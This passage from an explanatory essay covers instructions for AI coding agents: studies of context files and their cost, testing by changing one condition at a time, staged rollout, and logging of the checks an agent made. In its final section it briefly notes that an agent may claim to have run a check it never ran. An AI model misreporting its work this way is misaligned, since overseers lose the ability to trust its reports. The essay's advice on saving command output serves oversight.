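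Two of the study's other results are closer to experiments. The researchers broke each task into basic operations and scored skills by how well they supported those operations, with a penalty for conflicts with the task. Choosing the top skill by this score instead of by general relevance raised pass rates by 4.35 to 5.80 percentage points. On 23 tasks with three runs each, that is only three or four more successes out of 69, and the researchers designed the score after studying the same tasks.

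They also tested ways of organising several skills on 41 tasks, without changing the skills themselves. Telling agents which intermediate files to produce, and which later steps depended on them, raised pass rates by 6.5 to 11.4 points compared with a general request to use the skills. One task was to turn photographed receipts into a spreadsheet. GPT-5.5 failed all its runs under the other arrangements and passed all three when instructed to save the recognised text first. In one of those three runs, it went back to the saved text, corrected the extracted fields and rebuilt the spreadsheet. Intermediate files might also help agents follow a reused instruction, by giving them something to inspect when a context differs.

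### What extra text costs

The original AutoValue instruction was six words long, and the new one is more than 180. An author might reasonably worry that the extra length will make runs slower, more expensive or less successful. The closest evidence is research on context files, and its findings seem at first to conflict.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler et al., 2026) tested four coding agents on tasks with and without context files. The agents ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder. Some tasks came from popular repositories, for which a model wrote the context file, and others from less popular repositories whose developers had written one. InfoQ's *New Research Reassesses the Value of AGENTS.md Files for AI Coding* reported in March 2026 that such files may often hinder agents, but the paper's current version found no statistically significant change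 in success, which fell slightly with model-written files and rose slightly with developers' files. Costs rose by more than 20% on average with model-written files and by up to 19% with developers' files.

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, instead found that a context file reduced running time and output tokens when Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex recreated 124 small code changes from ten repositories. The median running time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, or 28.64%, and the mean fell by about 20%. Median output tokens fell by 16.58%, but median total tokens rose slightly.

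These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Lulla and colleagues did not evaluate whether the changes were correct, and only looked through 50 of them for obviously empty or random edits. Each of their tasks changed at most 100 lines, and a model had written the task description after seeing the finished change, which may have left less for the agent to work out. The other study measured success and cost on issues from real projects.

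Khatri tried to resolve the conflict in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) with 288 runs on 17 tasks. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 passed 53.3% of its runs without the file and 55.6% with it. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. In the near misses that Khatri inspected, the agents had made programming mistakes that no fact in the file would have prevented. The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect, since it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference.

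One line in a repository's file, a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes, seemed to help in Khatri's runs. With the file loaded, Claude Code ran the full suite less often, and its average time on that repository's tasks fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. This exploratory finding is based on five tasks and could be due to chance, but it makes sense that the warning would reduce full test runs and save time.

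The extra cost in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* came largely from the additional work agents did because of the files. They ran more tests, read more files and used the tools the files mentioned. For example, they used the package manager `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Most of the files included an overview of the repository, but the overviews did not help agents find the relevant code sooner. How much a check adds to a run therefore depends mainly on the work it causes. Reading one build setting adds little, but "review the whole repository for compatibility problems" could double the length of a run.

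All three studies tested each file in the repository it was written or generated for. They therefore couldn't measure the main benefit of a precondition, which comes in repositories where the precondition is false. It changes nothing where it holds, so its average overhead on tasks there is little evidence of its value elsewhere. The Ariane engineers faced a similar trade-off when they left three variables unprotected to save computing time.

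Extra text can also help for reasons unrelated to its meaning. *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that random rules improved a coding agent's performance as much as rules chosen by experts, and that the rules which helped individually were all prohibitions. An author who adds five preconditions and sees better results should try the instruction with five irrelevant sentences of similar length instead. If that version does as well, the improvement may not depend on what the preconditions mean.

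### Breaking one condition at a time

The AGNI method described earlier changes one part of an environment while keeping the instruction and the grader the same. An author can do this by hand with a copy of the home repository. For the AutoValue instruction, the tests might be:

| Change to the home repository | Correct result |
|---|---|
| None | The agent converts every class |
| The build targets Java 11 | It changes nothing and reports the version |
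| The build file doesn't state a version | It changes nothing and reports the gap |
| One class has a `byte[]` property | It converts the other classes and names this one |
| One class inherits its `byte[]` property from an interface | The same |
| A test passes null to a value class and expects an error | The record raises the error too |

AGNI keeps only tasks that an agent can finish, but several of these tests require the agent to stop. Testing on the unchanged repository is just as important, because an agent that always declines would pass the second and third tests. An instruction is ready only if the agent completes the task in the unchanged repository and stops when a test requires it.

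The grader must not rely on the same assumptions as the instruction. For the array tests, the grader could build two objects from separate arrays with the same contents and check that they are still equal, because the project's own tests might never do this.

Breaking one condition at a time keeps the work manageable. Testing six conditions this way takes seven versions of the repository, including the original, while testing every combination would take 64. But the author won't see problems that arise only when two conditions fail together, and Singh and colleagues likewise warn that their results don't show how agents handle several changes at once. Each version also needs repeated runs. If an agent skips a check in one run out of ten, it will still pass five runs in a row 59% of the time.

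The AGNI experiments are good evidence that this kind of test finds weaknesses, since every model did worse after a single change. It is a reasonable guess that instructions revised after such tests work better in new repositories, but the experiments retrained models instead of revising instructions.

An author should repeat the tests when the instruction, the model or the harness changes. Cheng and colleagues suggest keeping a set of representative tasks for this purpose and publishing the configurations in which a skill worked, so that other users know what to retest.

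### Rolling out by kind of context

Before the agent edits anything, the author can run the read-only checks in every repository. This usually takes little effort, and the author then doesn't need a sample for conditions that a script can evaluate reliably. The author might find, for example, that 80 of 1,000 repositories use Java 11 and that 20 have array properties.

They also provide groups for the rollout, such as old and new Java versions, services and published libraries, or repositories with and without array properties. The author can start with a few repositories from each group and add more from a group only after the instruction has worked in its first few. Choosing the first repositories at random is more likely to miss a small group, such as the 20 repositories with array properties.

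The first reviewers in each group should know the repositories well, since the instruction's author may believe the false assumptions in it. The rollout should also pause between stages long enough for errors to appear in use, which may take a month for a monthly report. At Bloomberg, wrong package names caused errors only when teams deployed their programs, so a rollout that waited only for the build to pass would have continued too soon.

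If a group produces a wrong result, the author should stop the rollout there, add the missing condition, and check whether earlier groups contain the same fault. This limits the damage from differences between contexts that the author knew about or could guess. A difference nobody thought of may be spread across all the groups, and grouping then has no advantage over a random sample. This case for staged rollout is based on reasoning, not on an experiment comparing it with other ways to release an instruction.

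### Recording what the agent checked

A report that says "migration complete" doesn't reveal whether the agent looked for arrays and found none or never looked. A log should therefore have an entry for each precondition, along with the versions of the instruction, model and harness:

| Condition | What the agent found | Result | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java 16 or later | The build targets Java 21 | Holds | Continued |
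| No array properties | `FileInfo` has a `byte[]` property | Fails | Left `FileInfo` unchanged |
| Not published to other teams | `Money` is in a package called `api`, with no publishing settings | Unclear | Left `Money` unchanged |

If somebody later discovers the problem with null values, the log shows which repositories the agent converted before anyone added it to the instruction. Without the log, the team would have to inspect every repository again. The Ariane engineers had a reason for leaving the horizontal bias unprotected, but someone reading only the source code could not have found that reason.

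Agents can report such findings reliably, at least in simple cases. The sentence that Xu and Wu added to agents' instructions also asked them to point out each conflict between the documentation and the code. Both agents then reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs. Without the sentence, Codex CLI had rarely mentioned them. An agent can still claim to have run a check that it didn't run, so the harness should save the command and its output beside the agent's summary.

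Somebody also has to read the log. In the personal-assistant system described earlier, a component recorded that it had stopped filtering, but nobody read the entry for five days. A weekly count of failed and unclear conditions for each group would be easier to follow than thousands of entries. A count of zero may mean that the check has stopped working. Including a test repository with a known array property, and confirming that it appears in the count, would help detect this.
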